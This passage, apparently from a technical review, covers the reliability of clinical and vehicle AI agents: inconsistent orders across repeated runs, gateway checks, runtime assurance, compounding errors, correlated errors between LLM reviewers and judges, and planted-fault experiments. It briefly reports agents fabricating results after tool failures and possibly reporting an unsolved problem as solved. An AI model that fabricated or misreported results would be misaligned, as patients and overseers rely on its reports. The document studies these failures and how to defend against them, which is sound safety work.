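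Chen, Qi and colleagues found that the most common failure of the model from which they built Cura 1T was in writing to the record. It often chose the right clinical action but wrote a request with a missing field, a wrong code or contents that did not match the instruction, and the request was refused. They raised its score from 84.7% in large part by training it on synthetic examples of such requests.

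*HealthAgentBench* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that no agent was best in every category of healthcare work. It used 75 different tasks, so its results can't be compared with those in the table.

### The same task, five times

Most of these scores come from a single attempt at each task. Jiang and colleagues chose single attempts because one wrong action can have serious consequences for a patient. In a September 2026 study, Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that the same concern is a reason to repeat each task, since one attempt can't show whether a wrong action will happen again.

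The researchers took ten tasks from each of the five types that can involve writing. They used two small open-weight models that a hospital could run on its own computers, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, both compressed to four-bit precision to save memory. They tested each model at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its next word. At 0.05 it nearly always picks the most likely word, and at 0.7 it varies more. They ran each task five times with identical inputs on each model at each temperature, for a total of 1,000 runs.

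Two runs counted as producing the same orders if the full contents and destination of every request matched. Separate comparisons covered missing orders, destinations and clinical content. The comparison of clinical content ignored times and differences in wording, such as "orthopaedic" and "orthopedic".

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order on at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
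| Of these, orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Ordered on some runs only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Sent orders to different destinations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average pass rate, all 50 tasks | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

With Llama at 0.7, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks in which it ordered anything. In 26 of these tasks, it placed an order on some runs but not others. In 28, including some of the same tasks, it recorded a different code, value, drug or dose, and sometimes a different analyte (the substance or quantity measured). On average, two runs chosen at random from the five had different orders 78% of the time.

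In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. It entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the higher number) on one run, 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number) on another, and 77 under the diastolic code on a third. In a magnesium task, the agent ordered one gram of the drug on one run, but on another it wrote an observation into the record instead.

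Missing orders rarely came from running out of time. In the 26 tasks where Llama placed an order on only some runs, it placed none on 72 runs, and declared itself finished on 61 of those. A missing order isn't always an error, because some patients needed nothing. With Qwen at 0.7, however, three referrals that the instructions called for went through on four runs and were lost on the fifth. The agent wrote a request that the software couldn't read, then repeated the mistake when it retried.

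The benchmark's pass or fail result missed much of this. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders differed across the five runs but the result was the same every time, nearly always a fail. A hospital that saw five identical failures might look for and fix only one fault when there were several. A pass can mislead too. Qwen never placed a potassium order at either temperature, yet it passed 46% and 40% of its runs on the potassium tasks because those patients didn't need one.

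Compression does not seem to explain the inconsistency, though it affects how the runs differ. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Qwen again at a temperature of 0.7 with eight-bit precision. Orders still varied between runs in the same ten tasks, but now the agent left out the order on some runs of each task rather than sending it to different destinations.

Setting the temperature to zero may not solve the problem either. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model, settings and question. When the computer handled one request at a time, each combination gave the same text all 20 times. When it handled several requests together, as a hospital's server would, four of the 12 gave more than one version. In the example the researchers describe, the versions recommended the same action in different words, so this finding is weaker than the one about orders.

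Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that their rates do not generalise. A frontier model might show none of this inconsistency. They also used the original version of the agent, which writes its own web requests, and many of the failures came from those requests. No agent passed all five runs of a task while varying what it ordered, so the study shows inconsistency only in the failures of weak agents. Their method needs only the requests, so a hospital could apply it to any model without seeing inside it. The requests don't reveal the cause, and even with complete transcripts, the researchers could not establish why Llama wrote a systolic value under a diastolic code.

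### Checks before an action

Designers can put checks between the model and the system that carries out its requests. Nowaczyk describes a series of these checks for his vehicle agent, which requests that a vehicle be derated after the vehicle's telemetry (the readings it sends back) shows an overheating battery. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

In a format check, a gateway compares the planner's proposed command with a fixed template. The template might require a vehicle number, a power limit between 50 and 100, the unit "percent" and a duration. If the unit is missing, the gateway rejects the command and returns an error that the planner can use to try again. The same check would stop a potassium order with no dose. It can't catch an order for 20 mEq when 40 was right, or one with another patient's record number, because both fit the template.

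**Preconditions.** The gateway then checks whether the command makes sense now. The vehicle should be online, for example, and the temperature reading should be recent. For a potassium order, the newest result should be below 3.5 and the patient should have no other potassium order. The gateway has to look these facts up itself, because the agent's summary could be wrong. If the agent ordered potassium based on Monday's 3.1, the gateway would find Tuesday's 3.7 in the chart and stop the order.

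A precondition check can fail without anyone noticing. Knorr and colleagues note that one malformed search term can make a FHIR server return an empty result instead of an error. A malformed search for existing potassium orders would then find none, and the gateway would allow a second one. They also describe contracts that check a call's result as well as its preconditions. After placing an order, the gateway could read the record back and check that it contains one order for 40 mEq, which would reveal an order sent to the wrong address.

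For a task as simple as potassium replacement, the gateway could calculate the dose and compare it with the agent's, which would catch most errors of reading, memory and arithmetic. But if a hospital can write the whole rule as a program, it hardly needs a language model to apply it. In the adrenal case from PhysicianBench, no short rule would have shown that the patient didn't need fludrocortisone. Preconditions therefore protect best in routine tasks and much less in cases that require judgement. Some designers use a second language model to review those cases, but this creates other problems.

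**Simulation.** The gateway next runs the digital twin to predict how hot the battery will get. This can catch a correctly written command that would make things worse, but not an error in the simulation's own inputs. If a faulty sensor reports 67 °C when the battery is at 42 °C, the simulation starts from 67 °C and predicts a danger that doesn't exist.

Hospitals have no comparable model of a patient. The nearest equivalent is a preview of what the request would change, which Nowaczyk recommends for agents that work through websites. A preview would show a new order for 40 mEq of oral potassium, but not its effect on the patient.

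Suppose the agent sends the potassium order and the server stores it, but the reply gets lost. The agent treats the order as failed and sends it again, so the patient may receive 80 mEq instead of 40. To prevent this, the gateway attaches a unique label, called an idempotency token, to each intended action. When the server receives the same label twice, it returns the first result without repeating the action.

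The wording of a command can also help. If "reduce power by 20%" arrives twice, the vehicle has 64% of its power left, whereas "set power to 80%" has the same effect however often it arrives. A token doesn't help if the agent forgets its earlier order and decides to place another, because the new order gets a new token. Only a search for existing orders would find that duplicate.

**Limits on authority.** The vehicle agent can read telemetry and run simulations freely, but it can make only reversible changes to a vehicle, within a fixed range. Nowaczyk would enforce these limits with permissions that expire quickly, and keep passwords out of the model's text so that the model can't reveal or misuse them. The limits hold even if the planner's reasoning is badly wrong.

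The agent can still do harm within the limits. A cap of 40 mEq per order would allow three orders in a row, so the hospital would also need a daily cap. A cap can also block correct treatment. A patient with a level of 2.9 should receive 60 mEq under the benchmark's rule, so someone would have to approve the larger dose.

In a **safe halt**, a failed check ends the process and sends the case to a person. The supervisor also stops an agent that has used up its allowance of steps, time or money, and records the reason. Halting works well when waiting is safe, but an overheating battery may keep getting hotter while the case sits in a queue. A halt also can't happen if every check passes a wrong command.

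### A valid order for the wrong patient

An order for the wrong patient can pass every one of these checks, because the format is correct, the dose is within the limits and the request is not a duplicate. A precondition gives some protection when the order depends on a test result, such as abnormal potassium, because the wrong patient's result is probably normal. A referral to a surgeon usually has no such precondition.

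Mismatched record numbers are easy to overlook. In one example from Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, the instruction concerns patient S6474456, but the agent's plan concerns patient S1023381. The researchers most likely paired the instruction with the log of a different run. In a hospital, the same mismatch would mean giving potassium to the wrong patient.

An agent may not notice such errors. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* describes a test of whether agents notice a patient-identity error when copying diagnosis codes into patient records based on real emergency visits. Agents can enter "UNKNOWN" or decline if they are unsure. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Klang and colleagues, which found that clinical agents acted without noticing such errors.

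A separate program can check the patient's identity before each entry. Telepatia's *Patient Mismatch Guard*, part of a commercial product that fills in medical records, rereads the name on the open chart and compares it with the name of the patient in the current session. If the names clearly differ, it blocks the entry and asks the user to confirm. If a name is missing, it lets the entry through. This spares staff needless interruptions, but it leaves patients unprotected when the software has the least information about who they are. Two patients with the same name would also pass. Comparing record numbers and dates of birth would be safer, though neither would help if the clinician had opened the wrong chart and every identifier agreed.

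### A simple controller in reserve

Those checks examine one request at a time, and some take too long for a machine that can become dangerous within seconds. For such machines, engineers use another safeguard, called runtime assurance. A complex controller, which may be a learned model, runs the machine in normal conditions. If a monitor detects that the machine is approaching a limit, a much simpler controller takes over. Engineers must verify beforehand that the simple controller keeps the machine safe starting from any state in which it might have to take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

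The takeover has to happen early enough. For a battery, the switching temperature could be

T_switch = T_max − rτ − Δ

where T_max is the highest safe temperature, r is the fastest rate at which the battery can heat up, τ is the delay before the simple controller takes effect, and Δ is how much further the temperature rises after that. With a maximum of 60 °C, a rate of 1 °C per minute, a delay of 2 minutes and a further rise of 4 °C, the monitor has to switch at 54 °C. If the battery can actually heat up by 3 °C per minute, it may reach 64 °C despite the switch.

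A control barrier function, one of the safeguards that Nowaczyk mentions, tightens the limit gradually instead. Let h be the remaining margin, T_max − T. The guard allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant chosen by the engineers. If α is 0.1 per minute, the battery may warm by up to 2 °C per minute when 20 degrees of margin remain, but only by 0.5 °C per minute when 5 degrees remain. As long as the engineers' model of the battery is right and the system can always find a command that meets the condition, the temperature can approach the limit but not cross it.

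Neither method works with a faulty reading. If the sensor reads 5 °C too low, the battery in the first example is really at 59 °C when the monitor switches, and it may reach 65 °C. The monitor should therefore have its own sensor, separate from the learned controller's. A lower switching temperature would add some protection, but vehicles would then lose power unnecessarily on hot days.

The monitor should also switch to the simple controller when conditions leave the range in which engineers tested the learned controller, even if the battery is still cool. Al-Refai and colleagues cite the standard ISO 21448, which stresses defining this range, detecting when the system has left it and falling back to safe behaviour. If the tests covered outdoor temperatures up to 40 °C, the simple controller should take over at 45 °C. Defining the range is easy for temperature but much harder for a language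 model's inputs, because nobody can list every kind of maintenance note or alarm that the tests covered.

Handing control back also needs a rule. If the learned controller resumed as soon as the battery fell below 54 °C, control could switch back and forth every few minutes. It would be better to wait until the battery cooled to, say, 48 °C, or until someone had looked at the vehicle. According to Nowaczyk, systems that combine fast and slow control usually fail because of poor coordination, such as unclear authority or missing handover rules.

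Runtime assurance is a strong objection to the claim that opacity in any module can compromise the whole system, because the simple controller can keep a battery below its limit even if nobody understands how the learned controller makes decisions. But this protection covers only the dangers the monitor measures, and it depends on people understanding the monitor and the simple controller. There is also little evidence so far of its use with agents. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed work on power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputers and communication networks, and found that designers in all four fields had made limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring.

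In medicine, the method suits devices with a well-understood fallback. Some automated insulin pumps, for example, return to a preset rate when they lose the glucose sensor's signal. An agent that places orders on a ward has no equivalent, because it can stop ordering, but that isn't safe for a patient with a low potassium level of 2.8 mmol/L.

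## How errors spread from one module to another

An agent's modules work in sequence, each using the output of the one before. How often a whole run succeeds therefore depends on how reliable each module is, whether their failures coincide, and what later modules do with wrong inputs.

### Multiplying the parts

Engineers call a system in which every part has to work a series system. If the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs:

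R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Suppose an agent has five modules, for perception, memory, reasoning, planning and action, and each is right 98% of the time. The chance that one cycle goes right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Twenty cycles involve 100 module steps, so the chance of finishing them without an error is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Twenty cycles is not unusual, since tasks in PhysicianBench took 27 tool calls on average.

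Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues similarly describe the performance of an agentic system as "multiplicative across components". No module can do another's job, so excellent planning can't make up for a missing temperature reading. But the 13% figure depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

Independence hardly matters within a single cycle. If the five modules never failed in the same cycle, their failure rates of 2% would add up to 10%, and 90% of cycles would go right. If they always failed together, 98% would. The true figure has to lie between these two. Over twenty cycles the range is much wider:

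| How failures coincide | One cycle without error | Twenty cycles without error |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 90% | could be 0% |
| Independently | 90.4% | 13% |
| All five modules fail together, but each cycle is independent | 98% | 67% |
| The same 2% of cases fail in every module and every cycle | 98% | 98% |

The last row would describe an agent that goes wrong only when a laboratory reports its values in an unusual format, and always does then. Each module has the same error rate in all four rows, so a hospital can learn little about long runs from that rate alone. A designer can avoid assuming that errors are independent by measuring each module's success rate only on cases in which everything before it went right. Multiplying these success rates gives the exact chance that nothing goes wrong.

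The formula also treats every error as permanent. If a check at the end of each cycle catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the chance that a cycle ends with an error falls from 9.6% to about 1%, and the chance of twenty clean cycles rises to about 82%. If the check catches only half the errors, the chance of twenty clean cycles is about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the check would have to catch 99.5% of errors.

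Some uncaught errors do no harm. An agent that misreads a potassium level of 4.2 as 4.3 has made a perception error, but it still correctly orders nothing because both values are above the threshold of 3.5. The chance of a safe run is therefore higher than the 13% chance of a run with no errors.

### Checks that share a blind spot

Since one good check helps so much, a designer may want to add a second. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and 10% still get through. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one weakness defeats several safeguards at once. For the cases in between, let p be the share of errors that each check misses and ρ the correlation between their misses:

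P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 lets 2.8% of errors through, and a correlation of 0.8 lets 8.2% through.

When one language model both acts and reviews, its errors in the two roles are likely to be highly correlated. If it has learned a wrong dose, it will probably approve that dose too. Using another company's model as the reviewer helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same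 trend.

Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, which would produce shared errors among people too. But people's errors seem to vary more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting differs from reviewing orders, so these numbers can't go directly into the formula, but they give some reason to expect a human reviewer to catch more of a model's errors than a second model would.

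Shared errors also distort testing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A hospital that used a strong model to grade a weaker agent would probably overestimate the agent's accuracy.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models were also less likely to correct an error in their own answer than one that came from outside. The shortfall averaged 64.5%, and it was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Showing the agent's order to a fresh copy of the model as if it were someone else's may therefore help, although the copy would have the same gaps in its knowledge.

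Checks can also fail together if they rely on the same input. If the agent's summary labels Monday's potassium level as Tuesday's, a second model and a pharmacist who see only that summary may well both approve the wrong order. A program that fetches the latest value from the record isn't affected by the wrong label.

### A delayed failure

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues don't say what the agent is doing in their example of a misperception at step t that surfaces as a failed action at t+7, but the vehicle agent could go wrong in this way:

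| Step | What the agent does | Why it looks sound |
|---|---|---|
| t | Reads a hot spot on the temperature map as being in cell group 7, when it is in group 1 | The map does show a hot spot |
| t+2 | Concludes that group 7 has drifted out of balance | The maintenance notes it fetched at t+1 mention an old imbalance in group 7 |
| t+4 | Chooses the tool that rebalances cells, instead of requesting a coolant inspection | A simulation at t+3 showed that an imbalance could produce this much heat |
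| t+7 | Sends the command, and the battery controller refuses it because group 7 is already balanced | The preconditions passed at t+5, and an operator approved the command at t+6 |

The only visible failure is a refused command. Someone who looks only at the last step might suspect the controller or retry the command while group 1 keeps getting hotter. The refusal is also one of the better outcomes, because if group 7 had been slightly out of balance, the controller would have accepted the command and the agent might have reported the problem as solved.

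The error becomes harder to catch as it spreads. Just after step t, a program could compare the reported location with the raw temperatures for each cell group. By step t+2, a reviewer has to judge a plausible diagnosis supported by a maintenance note. The note and the simulation are both real, but the agent looked for them because of its mistake, so they are much weaker evidence than they seem. If the agent then saves its diagnosis to memory, the error can also affect later runs.

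Qi and colleagues warn that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. Researchers have to plant errors to find out how often agents recover from them.

### Planted faults in a patient-record system

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted faults between medical agents and the record server. They used tasks from MedAgentBench but let the agents' orders reach the record, which the original benchmark did not. Of the 255 test tasks, 60 required a change to the record. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent gave the right answer, made any required change and made no forbidden one, such as a duplicate order or an entry for the wrong patient.

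| Planted fault | What happens | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects one search term, though its public description lists another that works | 152 |
| Temporary failure | The server returns a service error | 255 |
| Stale data | The agent receives an outdated result | 71 |
| Wrong patient | The agent receives another patient's data | 104 |
| Conflicting source | The agent receives a preliminary result that conflicts with the record | 104 |
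| Uncertain order | The request times out, and the server has stored the order in half the runs but not in the other half | 120 |

The researchers tested eight small open models, one of them in two modes. Depending on the model, 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with a fault failed, counting only tasks that the model had solved without one. These rates include runs in which the agent never reached the step with the fault, so agents that did reach it may have failed more often. About half of the faults were rejected searches or service errors, which come with an error message, so the rates cover both obvious faults and silent ones like the misread temperature map.

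Zhan and colleagues also built MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and the server. It fetches results again from the authoritative source, checks whom they belong to and retries failed reads. If an order times out, it compares the record before and after the order to see whether the server stored it. On the tasks each model could solve without a fault, MedGuard raised safe success under faults by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode succeeded on 87.8% of all tasks without faults. With faults, it succeeded in 44.8% of runs without MedGuard and 88.6% with it.

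In a follow-up, the researchers compared MedGuard with two simpler kinds of help. One was a checklist telling the agent to verify patient identity, evidence and the outcome of its orders. The other gave the agent the raw evidence from the record and let it draw its own conclusions. The table gives the share of runs with faults that ended in safe success:

| Model | No help | Checklist | Raw evidence | MedGuard |
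|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

For a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist. The raw evidence gave the agents the information they needed to notice many of the faults, but two of the three models in the table did barely better with it. This matters for the argument about opacity, because making an error visible to the next module is of limited use if that module doesn't act on what it receives.

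Retrying after a timeout can itself cause harm. In 60 runs, the server stored the order but the agent received a message that the outcome was unknown. With software that retried after an error, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode placed 51 duplicate orders. It placed five without that software and none with MedGuard.

MedGuard also failed in some tests. When the server stored an order but briefly left it out of the follow-up query's results, all four models in that test failed all 60 runs. Among the 202 runs per model that had a planted fault and required an action, forbidden changes fell from 67 to 5 with Gemma-3-12B but rose from 125 to 174 with Llama and from 22 to 71 with Phi-4-mini. The increases may have occurred because the guard helped weak agents get far enough to write something wrong.

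In one set of extra tasks, MedGuard made Qwen3.5 considerably worse. Its safe successes under faults fell from 481 to 297 out of 732, and it also completed many fewer of the tasks that had no planted fault. Judging by the logs, this probably happened because MedGuard replaced the server's error messages, which explained what was wrong with a faulty query, with a general notice that verification had failed. The agent then repeated the invalid request and never placed the order. Forbidden changes fell from 12 to zero, so a hospital that counted only those changes would have concluded that the agent had become safer.

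This is fairly direct evidence that opacity between modules can cause a failure, because one component did not pass on the reason for an error and the next could not correct it. But the researchers found the pattern afterwards and did not test a version of MedGuard that passes the message on.

These experiments can't show how often faults would harm patients, because nobody chose the mix of faults to match a real hospital, and frontier models may recover better than small ones. However, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) altered characters, words and data types in the replies that general-purpose agents received, and concluded that making a model larger does not make it fault-tolerant. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that a fault can also spread when an agent invents a result after a tool fails.

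*SSCBench* (2026) raises a problem with tests that plant an error and check whether the agent recovers. Suppose researchers plant a potassium level of 3.1 in two runs, when the true level is 3.7, and the agent orders 40 mEq of potassium in both. In the first run it later retrieves the true value and ignores it, while in the second it never receives the true value. The error and the outcome are the same, but the agent had a chance to notice the error only in the first run. A fair test of recovery therefore has to record what information reached the agent after the error was planted.

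### Agents that discuss a case

Some medical systems have several agents play different specialists, who discuss a case and agree on an answer, in the hope that one agent will catch another's mistake. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six such systems with their MedAgentAudit method. They read logs of discussions and defined ten kinds of failure. A language model then looked for these failures in 14,400 cases, drawn from six sets of medical questions, half of them with images.

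In 16.63% of cases, an agent stated a fact or described a visual detail that the case did not support. The rate was 36.14% on one set of radiology questions. These errors usually appeared when an agent first read the case, and they often remained in later steps. In one example, an agent chose the right answer to a question about a pathology photograph but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and the photograph for a scene from an operation. The other agents built on this description, and all the agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer.

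In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view during discussion instead of re-examining the case. When a coordinating agent combined the opinions, it sometimes accepted a claim because of the role of the agent that made it, such as "radiologist", without checking the image or text. The auditor found this in 35.30% of first-round summaries and 68.75% of third-round summaries. Selection may explain part of the increase, since cases that reach a third round are probably harder or more disputed.

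In 5.11% of cases, the team's final answer went against a minority of members who were correct. That share is small, but these are cases in which a second opinion could have prevented an error. Teams were more accurate than the same language model working alone in some settings, but many were less accurate where the single model was already strong.

The auditor's figures are probably somewhat high. Medical experts reviewed 200 failures it had reported and 200 cases where it had found none. They disagreed with 48 of the reported failures but found only 6 that it had missed. The study also observed the discussions without planting errors, so it can't establish how often an unsupported observation caused a wrong answer. Still, it gives good reason not to treat agreement among agents as independent confirmation, since they may all be relying on one agent's description of an image.

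Such measurements are scarcer for agents that monitor or control machines. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate over repeated cycles and that one agent's action becomes another's observation. They surveyed four engineering fields and found that none has standard tests of whether agents are trustworthy.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX provides a thoroughly investigated example of a false sensor reading that spread through automatic control. The function involved, MCAS, was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not agentic AI. It used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle was too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

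*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes two crashes. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right throughout the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots used their switches to bring it back up. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed it down again. This later happened more than 20 times in six minutes, until the pilots no longer fully countered it. All 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5°, 59.2° higher than the right. The crash killed 157 people.

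MCAS responded to the angle it received as its rules required. Indonesian investigators found that an earlier repair had left the Lion Air aircraft's sensor miscalibrated and that nobody had detected the error (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019, quoted by the US aviation regulator in FAA, 2020). Investigators disagree about why the sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft failed. The NTSB believes that something, most likely a bird, struck the sensor and broke off its vane, and it objected that the Ethiopian report had left out the evidence for this.

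Boeing relied on the pilots to catch MCAS errors, assuming they would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and follow the procedure for it. But the fault that set off MCAS also set off a stall warning, which shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. In this common-cause failure, one bad sensor both triggered the wrong action and made it harder for the crew to work out what was wrong.

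Boeing's tests did not reveal this because they did not simulate a faulty sensor. In a simulator, its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but without the other alerts that a faulty sensor would trigger. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it tested its pharmacists only with obviously wrong orders, and never with a wrong laboratory value that made the order, the agent's explanation and the summary consistent with one another.

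On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, with the same 20° difference, but switched off the automatic trim, flew on by hand and landed. The captain reported the alerts to an engineer, but the false reading was still there on the next flight.

The corrections the FAA required stop errors from spreading at several points. MCAS now uses both sensors, can act only once each time the angle rises too high, and can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots lose control of the aircraft's pitch.

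The error spread even though engineers could read the rules in MCAS and the system contained no opaque model. However, the FAA found that the crew's alert for a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

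## What is lost when a module cannot be inspected

When readings or records are missing, as when a 737 MAX cockpit lacks a sensor alert, people may never find out that something went wrong. If a language model orders potassium for a patient without explanation, people may see the fault but be unable to predict which other patients it will affect, because the model's internals are opaque.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues list what people can't see in an agentic system. The list includes the causal assumptions behind a plan, which may exist only inside a model, and the memories the agent wrote and retrieved, which a designer could simply record. They mostly treat these two kinds of information together, and note that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of the second kind.

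### Why explanations of single modules don't add up

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues imagine an investigator who has to find out why an agent failed and has an explanation of each module. For perception, the investigator has a saliency map, which highlights the influential parts of the image. For reasoning, they have attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly it drew on each word of its input. For action, they have a log of tool calls.

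Suppose the investigator has a saliency map, attention weights and an action log for the vehicle agent that mistook a hot spot in cell group 1 for one in group 7. The saliency map is brightest over the hot spot, so perception seems to have worked. The attention weights are highest on the maintenance note about an old imbalance in group 7, which was sensible to consult. The log shows a correctly written command to rebalance group 7. None of these explanations reveals the location error, and the investigator also can't compare them, because pixel scores and word weights have no common scale.

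The delay between an error and its effect makes this worse. The agent already believed the wrong location when it chose the tool, so an explanation based on its beliefs at the time makes the choice look reasonable. Each step can have a satisfactory explanation without those explanations accounting for the run as a whole.

The remaining difficulty Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues describe is that a working system handles many requests at once. If 200 vehicles each need eight steps, the investigator has 1,600 explanations to sort through. A timeout caused by an overloaded server may also look like a bad decision. They call this problem intractable, which seems too strong. Engineers who run ordinary software across many computers attach an identifier to each request and copy it onto every message that results from the request, and an agent's designer can do the same. To recognise an overload, the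 investigator would also need a record of how busy the server was.

They conclude that people need new methods for analysing whole systems, because better pictures of each module won't help enough. They think the existing methods work well for perception modules on their own, which may be too generous. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that a single pixel means nothing by itself. If a saliency map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the model may have responded to something else in the same pixels. Cinà, Röber and colleagues defend explanations in general, so their doubt about saliency maps carries some weight.

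### Shapley values and modules that can't be removed

A common way to explain a prediction is SHAP, which gives each input a share of the credit. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. With n inputs in a set N, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in S. In words, φᵢ is how much input i changes the prediction on average, over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

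Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of complications for the average patient. For one patient it predicts 20% from blood glucose alone, 14% from body mass index (BMI) alone and 30% from both. Glucose adds 10 percentage points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13. BMI adds 4 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so its value is 7. Together they account for the 20-point difference between this patient and the average.

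To calculate how much glucose contributed to a prediction, SHAP needs a prediction without it, which it usually gets by filling in glucose values from other patients and averaging the results. According to Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, there is no such substitute for a whole module. Five modules can be present or absent in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but an agent without perception has nothing to reason about, and an agent without an action module can't do anything. Most of the combinations therefore either fail trivially or have no meaningful score.

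Shapley's formula still divides credit among modules that cannot be inspected, but the result is useless for locating failures. If an agent with perception, reasoning and action modules completes 90% of its tasks, and none when any module is missing, the formula gives each module 30 percentage points, even if perception caused every failure.

Other researchers have nevertheless calculated Shapley values for parts of agents. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested a small language model with all 32 combinations of tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the Shapley value was 17.7 percentage points for tool use and −2.9 for planning (95% confidence interval −5.5 to −0.3). On 100 arithmetic questions, the model scored 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, but only 24% with all five components. This is a counterexample to the claim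 that most combinations are meaningless. It also fits badly with the idea that performance is multiplicative, since adding a component made the system worse. But the model could read the question and write an answer without any of the five components, so these results don't refute Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues' argument for modules that an agent can't run without.

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) compared Shapley values for planning, reasoning and action modules with scores from another language model. On algebra problems, the correlations were 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. The comparison used successful runs because these gave clear labels, so it better supports using Shapley values to divide credit for a success than to assign blame for a failure.

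A designer can often learn more by improving a module than by removing it. If a person types in the correct readings and the agent's success rate rises from 90% to 98%, faulty perception accounts for most of the failures. This test takes work but requires no access to the model's internals.

Averages don't show what went wrong in a particular run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP and a similar method with reading the record directly. On ordinary predictions, the SHAP-style explanations ranked the inputs consistently (rank correlation 0.86). On agents that booked flights or searched the web, they could show which kinds of behaviour generally went with success but didn't reliably identify the rule an agent had broken in a given run.

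In the direct reading, a language model checked each run against a list of rules without being told whether the run had succeeded. Failed runs were 2.7 times as likely as successful ones to contain an inconsistency in how the agent tracked the state of its task. This is a correlation, and the labels depend on the model that assigned them, but a label such as "the agent lost track of which flight it had cancelled" gives an engineer a starting point for investigating the failure.

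### What a checker has to see

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) comes close to directly testing the claim about opacity. It measures how well language-model judges catch planted errors depending on how much of an agent's run they can see.

Ghafouri added 15 tasks on replacing magnesium or potassium to MedAgentBench, because only three of the original tasks required a medication order. Two open-weight agents attempted all 315 tasks twice. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, which verified, for example, that the agent had looked up the laboratory result before placing an order. The agents produced 137 correct runs. Ghafouri wrote another 56 from the benchmark's solutions, including nearly all of those with medication orders.

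Each of the 416 faulty runs was a copy of a correct run with one planted error, and they covered eight types of fault. Six open-weight models judged the correct and faulty runs separately, giving 32,112 verdicts in all. The models were two versions of Qwen3, two of gpt-oss, and Google's Gemma 3 and MedGemma.

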